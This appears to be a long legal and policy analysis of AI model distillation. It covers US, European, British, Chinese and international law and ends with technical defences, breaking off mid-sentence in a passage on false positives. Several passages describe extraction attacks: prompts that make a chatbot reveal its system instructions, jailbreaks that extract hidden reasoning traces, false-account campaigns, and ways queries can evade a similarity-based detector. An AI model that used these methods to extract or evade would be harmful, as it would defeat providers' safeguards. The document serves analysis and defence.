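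In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company with a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, under trade secret law and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, among other claims. It alleged that someone at Pathway had used another health professional's credentials to get access, and had then written prompts designed to make the chatbot reveal its system instructions. That June, OpenEvidence sued another competitor, Doximity, over similar allegations. Pathway's alleged conduct fits these laws better than ordinary distillation does, because it combined a false identity with an attempt to extract information that OpenEvidence meant to keep hidden.

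Even so, the trade secret claim has weaknesses. If a few well-chosen sentences can make a chatbot output its instructions, a court may doubt that the company took reasonable measures to protect them. Observers found the trade secret claim highly questionable in the jailbreaking lawsuit that Sokhansanj mentions, which settled. Some companies also don't treat such text as secret. Anthropic, for example, publishes the system instructions for its consumer chatbot.

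Technical facts about a model can also be secret. OpenAI treated the widths that Carlini and colleagues calculated for its models as secret and asked them not to publish the numbers. They worked with OpenAI's permission, but someone without it who did the same calculation from ordinary API answers could argue that it was reverse engineering, which trade secret law treats as a proper means of learning a secret. Most providers forbid reverse engineering in their terms, and it isn't settled how far a contract can make a proper means improper.

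The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences of trade secret theft. The more serious one carries a maximum sentence of 15 years and requires that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A private Chinese company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls or dominates it. Evidence that China's military later used the company's models would help prosecutors, but they would still have to prove what the defendant intended or knew at the time of the theft. The other offence carries a maximum of 10 years and covers theft for anyone's economic benefit, whether or not a foreign state is involved.

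In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage. He had copied thousands of pages of confidential documents about Google's AI computing systems while planning to work with Chinese companies. The case involved identifiable secret documents and a defendant within reach of the court, both of which a distillation case would probably lack.

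### Copyright and technical locks

To win a copyright case, a provider would have to own a valid copyright and show that the distiller had copied original, protected material. American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), after a computer scientist tried to register a picture with his AI system as the sole author. A person who edits or arranges a model's text, rather than the provider, can own a copyright in that contribution. Karim (2026) asks in *Stealing the mind of a machine* whether distillation is theft or merely learning if nobody owns the outputs.

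The provider's own software is easier to protect, but the distiller never sees it. Sokhansanj thinks patents are a poor fit too, because distillation doesn't by itself copy a patented method. He notes that frontier developers haven't claimed it does.

In 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that had used notes written by the editors of Westlaw, an established research service, to train a competing search tool. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The decision helps providers less than it appears to, because Westlaw's notes had human authors and therefore had copyright protection that a model's answers lack. The ruling may harm AI companies when they are sued for copyright infringement more than it helps them sue others.

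The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 also forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film. A jailbreak gets around a technical measure too, but it usually produces new text with no human author, so the measure was not controlling access to a copyrighted work. Even someone who decrypted a reasoning trace could make the same argument.

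The argument is weaker for system instructions, because a person has usually written them and they may be long enough for copyright protection. It would fail if a safeguard stopped a model from reproducing song lyrics or books from its training data, because the safeguard would then be protecting copyrighted work.

Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for a DMCA exemption to test generative AI for bias and other flaws. The office advised against it in October 2024. It found that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from providers' control over their platforms, for instance through account suspensions, and that an exemption would not solve them. The finding made it seem less likely that ordinary safeguard testing breaks the DMCA, but it did not give researchers the certainty they wanted.

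### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets conditions for secrecy similar to those in American law. It expressly allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public. Its preamble adds that the parties can agree otherwise by contract, although national law may limit such agreements. A provider would point to its contractual ban on reverse engineering. A distiller might reply that the directive's main text does not make the exception for publicly available products subject to contract. It is also uncertain whether a model that stays on the provider's servers counts as a "product".

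European law is more tolerant than American law of copying a program's behaviour. When SAS sued World Programming in England, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, and that a licensee may study how it works to discover the ideas behind it. An English judge later refused to enforce the $79 million award SAS had won in the United States over the same conduct, which was largely lawful in Europe.

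EU law requires member states to punish illegal access to computer systems only when someone gets past a security measure, which resembles the American idea of a gate. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader. A person commits its basic offence by making a computer perform a function with the intention of getting access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

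British courts have also been more willing than the US Supreme Court to consider what the computer's owner consented to. In a 1999 case the House of Lords held that permission to view some data doesn't extend to other data of the same kind. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million e-mails. It held that a company's implied consent to receive e-mail didn't cover messages meant to disrupt its system. A prosecutor could argue that a provider's consent to ordinary queries likewise doesn't extend to a campaign it has forbidden. But the 2006 case involved damage to a system, and a court might hesitate to treat millions of paid queries the same way.

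Britain's copyright statute also differs in protecting some works that have no human author. The copyright belongs to whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation, which for a chatbot's answer could be the provider or the customer who wrote the prompt. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection.

Chinese law is less favourable to distillers than the Chinese government's public statements might suggest. Since October 2025, the revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law has forbidden companies to use fraud or circumvent technical protections to obtain and use data that another company lawfully holds, if this harms the other company and disrupts competition. A developer that used thousands of false accounts to collect answers from a competitor's model would struggle to argue that the law didn't apply, although a court would have to decide whether answers generated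 on request count as data the competitor holds.

Chinese courts have protected an AI model under the same law. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sued the maker of a competing camera app over a filter that turned people into comic characters. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling that the competitor had competed unfairly by using a model with essentially the same structure and parameters as Douyin's. The case concerned a copy of the model itself, but a student model has different weights from its teacher, so an American provider would have to rely on the rule about data instead.

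Chinese courts have also been more generous with copyright. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture that a man had made with an image generator, because his choice of prompts and settings showed enough creative effort. But the copyright belonged to the user, so the decision wouldn't help a provider.

Anthropic could in principle sue in China, where the defendants and their assets are. But it would have to show competitive harm in a market it refuses to serve. The courts there also answer to the Communist Party, and Beijing calls the accusations unfounded.

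### Whether distillation is theft

No lawsuit or prosecution over distillation itself appears to have become public in 2026. American prosecutors could charge people in China, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that such charges would be hard to enforce under any law. It therefore argues for national security measures instead. A provider that sued would have to reveal how it identifies distillers, and might have to answer questions about its own training data.

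In the absence of a court judgment, much of the public argument has relied on the word "theft". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who attributes Chinese models' rapid progress partly to "theft via distillation". The main bill on the subject in Congress is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

The law normally reserves the word "theft" for taking property from its owner, and a provider whose model has been distilled still has its weights, secrets and service. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that bootleg Elvis Presley records were not "stolen" goods merely because they infringed copyright. An English court decided in 1979 that a student who borrowed an exam paper to read the questions had not stolen the information in it. Modern trade secret laws do use the language of theft for information,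 but only if the information is secret.

People who object to model extraction usually object to free-riding. A developer may spend billions of dollars on a model, and a competitor can then get some of the benefit for the price of the queries. American law has occasionally recognised this complaint. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the Supreme Court stopped a news agency from copying a rival's fresh reports, even though nobody owned the news. Later courts have applied that principle only narrowly, partly because competitors routinely learn from one another's products.

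Sokhansanj argues that if lawmakers treated every breach of the terms as theft, the concept would have "no limiting principle". His main worry is that treating distillation as trade secret theft in espionage and sanctions law would gradually give AI companies a property right in text they didn't write, which they could use against American competitors and open-model developers. He would rather target the use of false accounts. Existing law supports this approach, because the strongest claims under the hacking, fraud and trade secret statutes all involve deception.

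The accusation is also awkward for the companies that make it. In August 2026, units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic, accusing it of one of the "most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property in history", according to Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026). Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). The music companies and book authors at least have copyrights to rely on. But a company's past conduct doesn't make it lawful to deceive that company, so the charge of hypocrisy is a weaker response to a legal claim based on false accounts than to rhetoric about theft.

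### How the rules apply to the five cases

The table gives the likely position under American law.

| Case | Hacking | Fraud | Trade secrets | Copyright and DMCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor in its own name | Unlikely, unless the provider had already banned it | Possible if it lied about its purpose | Weak for ordinary answers | Weak |
| Competitor with false accounts | Plausible, especially after a ban or a false identity check | Plausible | Possible if it obtained hidden traces or instructions | Weak |
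| Public evaluation institute | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Intelligence service with a front company | Uncertain | Possible if the firm lied about its client | Weak for test results | Weak |
| Independent researcher | Unlikely, but riskier after a ban | Unlikely | Possible only if the researcher extracts something secret | Weak for ordinary refusal tests |

The competitor with false accounts faces the greatest legal risk, but much depends on details the description omits. If it rented the accounts from willing people and no one checked their identities, prosecutors would probably prefer fraud charges to hacking charges. If it bought stolen API keys, they could bring both.

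The front company is a real business with its own account, so it may have passed every access check honestly. If nobody asked who its clients were, failing to name them might not count as lying. Test scores from a model that anyone can query are hardly trade secrets. A firm in the United States might still have to notify the Attorney General, because federal law requires this of people who act there under a foreign government's direction. The law exempts legal commercial transactions, and the firm would no doubt rely on that exemption.

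Some precedents favor independent researchers. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that academics would not violate the CFAA by creating fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, even though this broke the sites' terms. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. But that policy covers research into security flaws, and it isn't clear that a model's tendency to answer harmful questions is one. The policy also doesn't stop providers from suing.

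If the provider closes the researcher's account during the study, opening another under a colleague's name to finish the count would turn an ordinary breach of terms into possible hacking, as it did for the distillers. The risk would be greater in Britain because the Computer Misuse Act has no general defence for good-faith research.

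## International law: espionage, sovereignty and state responsibility

Domestic laws on computer crime, fraud and trade secrets apply mainly to people and companies. When a government, or a company acting on its behalf, queries a foreign model, the state may also have broken international law.

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts treat most of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act only if two things are true:

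1. The conduct is attributable to the state.
2. The conduct breaches an international obligation of the state.

Breaking another country's domestic law does not by itself make a state responsible under international law. A campaign could violate American hacking law without breaching any obligation that China owes the United States.

Hardly any legal writing applies these rules to API queries. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) covers copyright, trade secrets and contract. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) comes closest, but it covers states that break into AI infrastructure to copy weights or corrupt training data. Most of what follows therefore applies existing rules by analogy.

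### When conduct counts as a state's own

Conduct is easiest to attribute to a state when the actor is a state organ, such as a ministry, an intelligence service, an army or a local authority. Under Article 4, anything an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, even if it is commercial, so an intelligence service that buys API access is acting as the state. If the Chinese military researchers who distilled GPT-3.5 did so as part of their official duties, their queries were probably acts of China, and the only remaining issue would be whether the queries broke a rule of international law.

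A private company's conduct is not normally an act of the state, but under Article 8 it is if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct. A developer's campaign to collect Claude's answers through false accounts would be an act of the state if a ministry told the developer to do it, but probably not if the ministry only told the developer to catch up with American models.

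International courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had funded and supported in Nicaragua. The court held that even heavy subsidies and general control were not enough, and that the United States would have needed "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups. Even under that test, a state must help to plan or supervise a group's operations as well as pay for and equip it.

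A company's conduct is not attributable to a state merely because the state owns the company. The International Law Commission describes a case in which a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the state, because nobody had proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. Likewise, a government's shares in an AI developer would not be enough to make the developer's queries acts of the state.

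Finally, under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 were not acting for Iran. But Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, and the International Court of Justice held that this decision turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Ordinary approval generally falls short of adoption. China's Ministry of Commerce has defended distillation in general, but it would be hard to argue that the Chinese government has adopted conduct it denies took place.

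### Why government awareness is not enough

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that six Chinese companies had extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness alone meets none of the tests above, because a government can know about a campaign without ordering it, controlling it or accepting it as its own.

In the advisory's "Attribution" section, the agencies use the word to mean identification. They name the companies and the models that each one distilled, but no official who gave instructions. A tribunal that heard claims between Iran and the United States required a claimant to "identify with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State".

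An intelligence assessment that something is "likely" may also be too weak to win a case, even if it justifies a warning to companies. International law has no single standard of proof, but courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence" in such cases, according to *Scenario 09*, a legal analysis of economic cyber espionage by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia.

Anthropic cites the Chinese government's legal power over Chinese companies. That power makes state direction more plausible, but it shows only that the government could have directed the companies. Evidence that the government ordered the campaign, that it contracted for the collected data, or that officials helped plan the campaign would be much stronger.

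### Broken contracts and peacetime spying

Even a campaign ordered by a state would be wrongful only if it breached an international obligation. The advisory's main legal complaint is that the Chinese companies violated American providers' terms of use. But a state does not break international law merely by breaking a contract. The International Law Commission says something more is necessary, such as a denial of justice when the other party sues in the state's courts. If a Chinese agency broke Anthropic's terms and a Chinese court then refused to give Anthropic a fair hearing, the United States might have a claim, but it would concern the court's conduct rather than the queries.

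Spying between states in peacetime is also not generally unlawful under international law. Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law while sending spies abroad themselves, and no treaty bans the practice as a whole. In CCDCOE's hypothetical case, a military unit breaks into another country's technology companies and copies hundreds of terabytes of data, including trade secrets. The centre concludes that, according to the prevailing opinion, no customary rule prohibits even this. It cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential 2017 guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, which draws no legal distinction between economic cyber espionage and other kinds.

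If breaking into a company's computers to steal its secrets does not breach a general ban on espionage, neither does buying answers from its API. But a state can break other rules by how it spies. In the hypothetical case, a diplomat also took part from an embassy in the victim's country, a misuse of the embassy that clearly violated diplomatic law.

### Whether a query violates sovereignty

A state's sovereignty includes authority over the computers on its territory. One of the main disputes in the law of cyber operations is whether another state violates that sovereignty merely by getting into those computers.

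Britain treats sovereignty in this area as a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervention, rather than as a separate rule. Few states have supported this view, and the United States has avoided taking a clear position. According to Kurosaki, both countries want to preserve their freedom to spy through foreign networks.

The Tallinn experts accepted that sovereignty is a rule, but most thought a remote operation violates it only if it has some harmful effect, such as physical damage, equipment failure or interference with a government function. Germany, Canada and the Netherlands have broadly endorsed this approach.

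The African Union rejects the idea that unauthorised access must cause a minimum level of harm to be unlawful. In their common position of January 2024, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, its 55 members declare that "any unauthorized access by a State" to computer infrastructure in another state is unlawful. The union argues that a harm threshold would favour the most powerful states, which have the best technical means of entering other countries' systems. France takes a similar view of unauthorised penetration.

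Austria's position is harder to classify. Austria generally considers sovereignty violated only when there is interference with territory or government functions, but says that "industrial cyber espionage against corporations" may also violate it, according to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*. Just Security notes that Austria does not explain why spying on a chip manufacturer should count if other harmless intrusions do not.

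Terry, in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, defends the stricter view that cyber espionage can violate sovereignty without causing harm. He points out that a foreign aircraft violates sovereignty by flying over a country without permission, even if it damages nothing. The United States complained on this basis about a Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023. Terry argues that supporters of a harm threshold would have to show that states have created an exception for cyber espionage, and that too many states oppose one. His argument about intrusions is strong, but the law remains unsettled because many states have openly supported a threshold.

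The positions would probably apply to AI models as follows:

| Position | State breaks into a server and copies weights | State queries an API through false accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | No breach unless coercive | No breach unless coercive |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (majority) | Usually no breach without harmful effects | No breach |
| Austria | Possible breach | Unclear |
| African Union and France | Breach | Depends on whether the access was authorised |

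Under the Tallinn approach, API queries would not ordinarily violate sovereignty, because the provider's servers keep working and the customer pays for the computation. A campaign might cause a loss of functionality if it overloaded the service, but a distiller wants answers and so has little reason to overload it.

The African Union's approach is harder to apply because its section on sovereignty doesn't define "unauthorized". The provider built its service to receive customers' text, and its own software returns the answers. As Sokhansanj observes of American law, distillers use ordinary access channels such as subscriptions and API keys. Using these channels looks more like an ordinary purchase than an intrusion.

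A state that wanted to call the access unauthorised would reply that deception invalidates the provider's consent, since Anthropic would not have answered a Chinese company that gave its real name. This argument is reasonable, but if the provider's terms alone determine what is authorised, a private company could create a violation of American sovereignty by changing its terms of service. A foreign ministry that used a script to save press releases from a website might violate international law if the site's terms banned automated downloads.

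The argument would be stronger if the host government had imposed the restriction, as the United States did when it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5. A foreign agency that used the model while that order was in force would have evaded a government decision as well as a company's preferences. Even then, the United States would need to explain why evading its export law intrudes on its territory.

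The case for a sovereignty violation is also stronger when a state extracts hidden information than when it collects ordinary answers. Terry argues that a state exercises governmental power abroad when it secretly copies data that the local police would often need a court order to obtain. The police need no court order to ask Claude a question, but they might need one to get a reasoning trace that Anthropic withholds. A state's use of a jailbreak to extract such traces would be closer to the intrusions Terry describes, though the traces would still have come through the API.

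Any claim would also depend on where the servers are. A request to an American model may go to a data centre in Ireland or Japan, and under Terry's reasoning the relevant territory would then be Irish or Japanese. By contrast, Austria says that data merely passing through a country's infrastructure does not violate that country's sovereignty if the infrastructure keeps working normally. On this view, a state could route its queries through Singapore without violating Singapore's sovereignty.

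### Intervention and due diligence

The ban on intervention protects a state's freedom to decide matters such as its political system, economic policy and foreign policy. A violation requires coercion, which the African Union defines broadly as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, whether or not it succeeds.

API queries don't fit even this definition, because a state that collects a model's answers is not trying to make another government do anything. Distillation may make American controls on chip exports less effective, but it doesn't force the government to change them. Kurosaki reaches the same conclusion about stolen weights, because the theft takes away a valuable asset but doesn't compel a change in policy.

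The target is also usually a private company. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that a cyberattack on a single business normally violates neither sovereignty nor the ban on intervention, because running the business is not a function of the state. Its example is a 2014 attack on the Sands casino company, which investigators suspected Iran of carrying out. The attackers permanently destroyed large amounts of data, yet the United States did not call the attack a violation of international law. It would be strange to treat paid queries more severely. Governments increasingly describe AI models as strategic assets, which could weaken this argument, but a provider still runs its API as a business.

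A government's awareness matters most under the rule of due diligence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Austria and the African Union both apply this rule to cyber activities. If a state knows, or should know, that its territory is being used for such an activity, it must take reasonable steps to stop it. Austria gives the example of a criminal group that encrypts a foreign ministry's files and demands a ransom, while the government of the country where the group operates refuses to investigate.

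If the Chinese government knew about the distillation campaigns, that may satisfy this rule's knowledge requirement. The United States would not have to prove that China ordered the campaigns, but it would have to show that they were contrary to one of its own rights as a state. The African Union describes the duty as one to prevent internationally wrongful acts, and distillation by a private company probably isn't one. Austria's wording is a little broader, but a breach of a provider's terms affects the provider's rights, not obviously those of the United States.

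Some governments also doubt that due diligence is a binding rule in cyberspace. In 2015 a group of experts from 20 countries, including China and the United States, recommended similar conduct as a voluntary norm for states.

### The promises of 2015

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies a commercial advantage. G20 leaders endorsed a similar commitment that November.

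These promises fit state-backed distillation better than the general law of espionage does, because they specifically address spying for commercial gain. They also cover a government that knowingly supports theft by others. A government might be supporting a campaign if it supplied money, false identities or computing power, but not if it merely knew about the campaign.

The word "theft" is another obstacle to applying the promise to model extraction. In 2018 the United States accused China of breaking the promise when it charged two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into companies' networks and copied confidential data. A model's ordinary answers are not confidential, but a campaign to extract hidden reasoning traces or system instructions could break the promise if a government conducted or supported it.

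Neither text is a treaty, and most lawyers regard both as political promises. Breaking either would damage a government's credibility and could lead to diplomatic complaints, but would not necessarily be an internationally wrongful act. CCDCOE notes that the 2015 UN experts' report left economic cyber espionage out of its norms, which is some evidence that states had not agreed on a general rule.

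### Trade secrets under the TRIPS agreement

Article 39 of the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), including China and the United States, to protect trade secrets. Members must enable people and companies to prevent others from acquiring or using their secret information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". The conditions for secrecy are much like those in American law.

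A Chinese company might argue that distillation is honest commercial practice, since Fudan University (2026) describes it as a widely accepted industry technique. But a footnote to Article 39 gives breach of contract as an example of a dishonest practice. The footnote also covers third parties who acquire information when they know, or are grossly negligent in not knowing, that it was obtained through such practices. It could therefore apply to a developer that buys hidden traces from a reseller. The article does not protect ordinary answers, because they are not secret.

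The duty under Article 39 of TRIPS mainly concerns the law that each country provides. China must give a foreign provider a way to protect its trade secrets there, but the article does not expressly prohibit governments from spying. According to CCDCOE, there is no international consensus that TRIPS protects trade secrets against espionage by a foreign state.

China also has laws that appear to provide this protection. MLex's *China charts broader trade secret protection for specialized AI models* (2026) reports that in August 2026 China's market regulator publicised what it called the country's first trade secret enforcement case over an industry-specific large model. To show that foreigners cannot get this protection, the United States would want an example of an American provider that sought a remedy in China and was unfairly denied one, but no provider appears to have tried.

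A recent WTO case brought by the European Union gives complainants some encouragement. In July 2025 arbitrators held that Chinese court orders barring patent owners from pursuing lawsuits in other countries violated TRIPS, according to *The WTO TRIPS Agreement and Conflict of Laws Rules*. The arbitrators also read Article 1.1 of the agreement as a duty not to frustrate other members' protection of intellectual property. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) criticises this reading for going well beyond a duty to make enforcement available at home. The centre, which represents developing countries, adds that the arbitrators gave Article 1.1 only a supporting role.

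The patent case offers only weak support for arguing that China frustrates American trade secret law by tolerating distillation, because that case concerned orders from Chinese courts, which are state organs, and not a failure to restrain private companies. China could also stall an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the WTO's regular appeals body, which has not functioned since 2019 because Washington blocked the appointment of new members. The patent case avoided this problem because arbitrators heard it under a voluntary arrangement, which the United States has not joined.

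### How a state may respond

A government doesn't have to prove any breach before it resorts to retorsion, the legal term for unfriendly but lawful acts. It can expel diplomats, end voluntary aid or impose many kinds of embargo. Just Security recommends that Washington respond to distillation with export restrictions and financial sanctions under American law. These measures can be retorsion as long as they don't violate a treaty or another duty owed to China.

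Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as refusing to carry out a treaty obligation. A state may take them only in response to an earlier wrongful act by the state it targets. The International Law Commission attaches several other conditions:

- The injured state must first demand that the other state comply and, except for urgent measures, give notice and offer to negotiate.
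- The measures must be proportionate and must not involve force.
- Their purpose must be to make the other state comply, not to punish it.
- Their effects must be reversible as far as possible.

A state that takes countermeasures after wrongly concluding that another state broke international law can itself break the law. The case against China has gaps, and if the United States suspended a treaty obligation because of distillation but could not prove attribution and breach, China could complain that the United States had violated the treaty. WTO rules are stricter, because a member generally needs authorisation before it suspends trade obligations in retaliation.

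Suppose an American military unit broke into a Chinese developer's servers and deleted the answers it had collected from Claude. In the African Union's view, the break-in would violate China's sovereignty unless it was a valid countermeasure. It probably wouldn't be, because China might have committed no earlier wrong, and permanent deletion is hard to reverse. In Britain's view, the break-in might not violate any rule on sovereignty. A strict rule would help the United States protect its AI systems from intrusion but would also restrict American intelligence agencies, a kind of trade-off that Kurosaki calls a paradox.

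Defensive steps by the provider are much less risky. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The advice is an act of the United States, but a company that freely follows it is not acting on the government's instructions. Anthropic's defences are therefore hard to attribute to the United States, under the same rule that makes Moonshot's queries hard to attribute to China.

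If a distillation campaign were an internationally wrongful act, the responsible state would have to stop it and make reparation. The state could not restore the earlier situation if a developer had already published the weights of a model trained on the extracted answers. It might owe compensation instead, and the amount would be as hard to calculate as damages for breach of contract.

### The competitor, the institute and the intelligence service

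If a competitor queries a model through false accounts, the queries are the company's own acts unless a state instructed, directed or controlled the campaign, or later adopted it. If a ministry ordered the campaign, it would be easy to attribute to the state, but it would still be doubtful whether it broke international law. The strongest complaint would be that the ministry had broken the 2015 promises by seeking hidden reasoning traces for its country's companies. If the government only knew about the campaign, the provider's home state would have to rely on due diligence, and would struggle to identify which of its rights the company had infringed. It could still respond with retorsion.

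**A public evaluation institute testing a foreign model.** An institute inside a government department is a state organ, so its tests are acts of the state. A privately run institute is not necessarily a state organ, even if it receives public money. Either kind of institute does not appear to breach any international obligation by paying for access under its own name and receiving answers. If some of its cybersecurity questions violate the provider's terms, the resulting dispute is contractual.

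The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested closed American models for a published safety study, and may have needed to reach them by a route that the providers' regional restrictions forbid. Under a broader rule such as the African Union's, those tests could violate American sovereignty if using such a route were enough to make the access "unauthorized" and if the government-backed laboratory counted as part of the Chinese state.

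A regulator should be more careful than a research institute. Terry notes that states generally regard it as a violation of their sovereignty when foreign officials conduct criminal investigations on their territory without their consent. By analogy, an official who secretly tested a foreign model to gather evidence for a fine might be exercising law enforcement powers abroad. Asking the provider openly for access, as the EU's AI Act allows, reduces this risk.

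A state does not escape responsibility when its intelligence service queries a model through a front company. The company's staff act on the service's instructions, and international law can disregard a company's separate identity when the company is merely a device for evasion. It is difficult, however, to identify the service behind the company.

The service probably broke no general rule by asking how well the model can help with hacking. The 2015 promises don't apply, because the service wants the answers for its own operations and not to help companies compete. Its legal position would change if it passed hidden information to a domestic AI developer for commercial use.

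Where the queries are sent from could matter more than their content. If the consulting firm sends them from the intelligence service's own country, there is little basis for a claim except under the strictest view of sovereignty. If intelligence officers run the firm inside the country whose model they are testing, they are carrying out a state operation on foreign soil without permission. CCDCOE considers that a diplomat who spies on companies from within the victim's country might violate its sovereignty by acting there, but that a military unit doing the same from home would not violate it on that ground. The centre's example involves breaking into computers, so it applies to API queries only by analogy. Whether or not the officers violated its sovereignty, the host country could arrest them under its own law, or expel them if they had diplomatic immunity.

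## Technical defences and what they cost legitimate users

Providers can rarely win damages from the companies behind large distillation campaigns, and governments would struggle to show that a foreign state had broken international law. Providers therefore rely mainly on technical defences. They can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns in traffic, return less information, or alter and mark their answers. All these defences also affect customers who are not trying to copy a model.

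### Checking who the customer is

An identity check can stop a distiller before it sends any queries. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and founders use the same routes, and they often have less paperwork to show than established companies.

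Identity checks mainly make false accounts more expensive. A reseller with 20,000 accounts can replace a banned one almost for free if signing up requires only a new e-mail address. If each replacement needed a verified identity that cost $50 on the black market, replacing all 20,000 would cost $1 million.

A customer check confirms only that the customer exists, so a competitor's employees could pass it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the September advisory singled out StepFun for spreading its work across a pool of employee accounts. People who buy access from a reseller may never go through the provider's check.

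### Detecting campaigns in traffic

In one example Anthropic gives, distillers told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same narrow skill. Providers therefore examine queries in groups, along with information about the accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

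Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that reads only the text of the queries. It converts each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. It then measures the similarity of any two queries x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The result is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. The detector takes a window of 1,500 incoming queries and compares it with 1,500 queries from past ordinary traffic, using a score called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

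MMD² = average k within the new window + average k within ordinary traffic − 2 × average k between the two

Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 between two ordinary queries, 0.50 between two of a distiller's queries, and 0.25 between an ordinary query and a distiller's. Compared with ordinary traffic, a window containing only the distiller's queries scores 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30, while another window of ordinary traffic scores 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. The researchers needed no examples of distillation to set the alarm threshold. They compared ordinary traffic with itself many times and chose the score that 95% of the comparisons fell below.

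Researchers tested the detector on 14 pairs of extraction queries and normal queries. It flagged every window that consisted entirely of extraction queries and only 0.3% of the ordinary windows. It caught 93.7% of windows in which 10% of the queries were extraction queries, and 59.0% of those in which 5% were. A rival method caught 70.5% of the 5% windows, but it also flagged 14.2% of the ordinary ones. When simulated attackers adapted to the detector, it caught fewer of the 5% windows, but the attackers' student models also became less accurate.

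These are good results for such a simple method, but the test was easier than a provider's real task. The normal queries in each pair usually came from one narrow dataset, such as film reviews or news articles, whereas a frontier provider's legitimate customers send code, contracts, homework and much else. The researchers also ran everything offline. The detector needs clean examples of ordinary traffic, and when 5% of those examples came from extraction, it flagged 62.7% of the ordinary windows. A provider may find it hard to assemble a clean set if distillers have been querying its models since 2024.

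The October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues compared six extraction methods and tested ten defences, including this detector. The detector caught all 20 batches of queries from a method that generated its own questions from templates and follow-ups. Another method used a fixed pool of questions, 80% of which came from real chatbot users, and the detector caught none of its 20 batches. These batches contained only 50 queries each, and the June study had found that small windows made the detector much less sensitive. Still, the result suggests that a provider can't rely on query text alone to detect a distiller that asks ordinary questions.

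The benchmark measured false alarms on only four batches of harmless traffic, which is too few to give a reliable rate. The detector flagged none of them, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate as high as 50% could do the same. An older detector's 25% rate means it flagged one batch.

### Why most flagged customers may be honest

Even a very accurate detector can flag mostly honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose that a provider has a million accounts and that 100 of them are distilling. A detector catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 99 distillers and 9,999 honest customers, so the chance that a flagged account is guilty is

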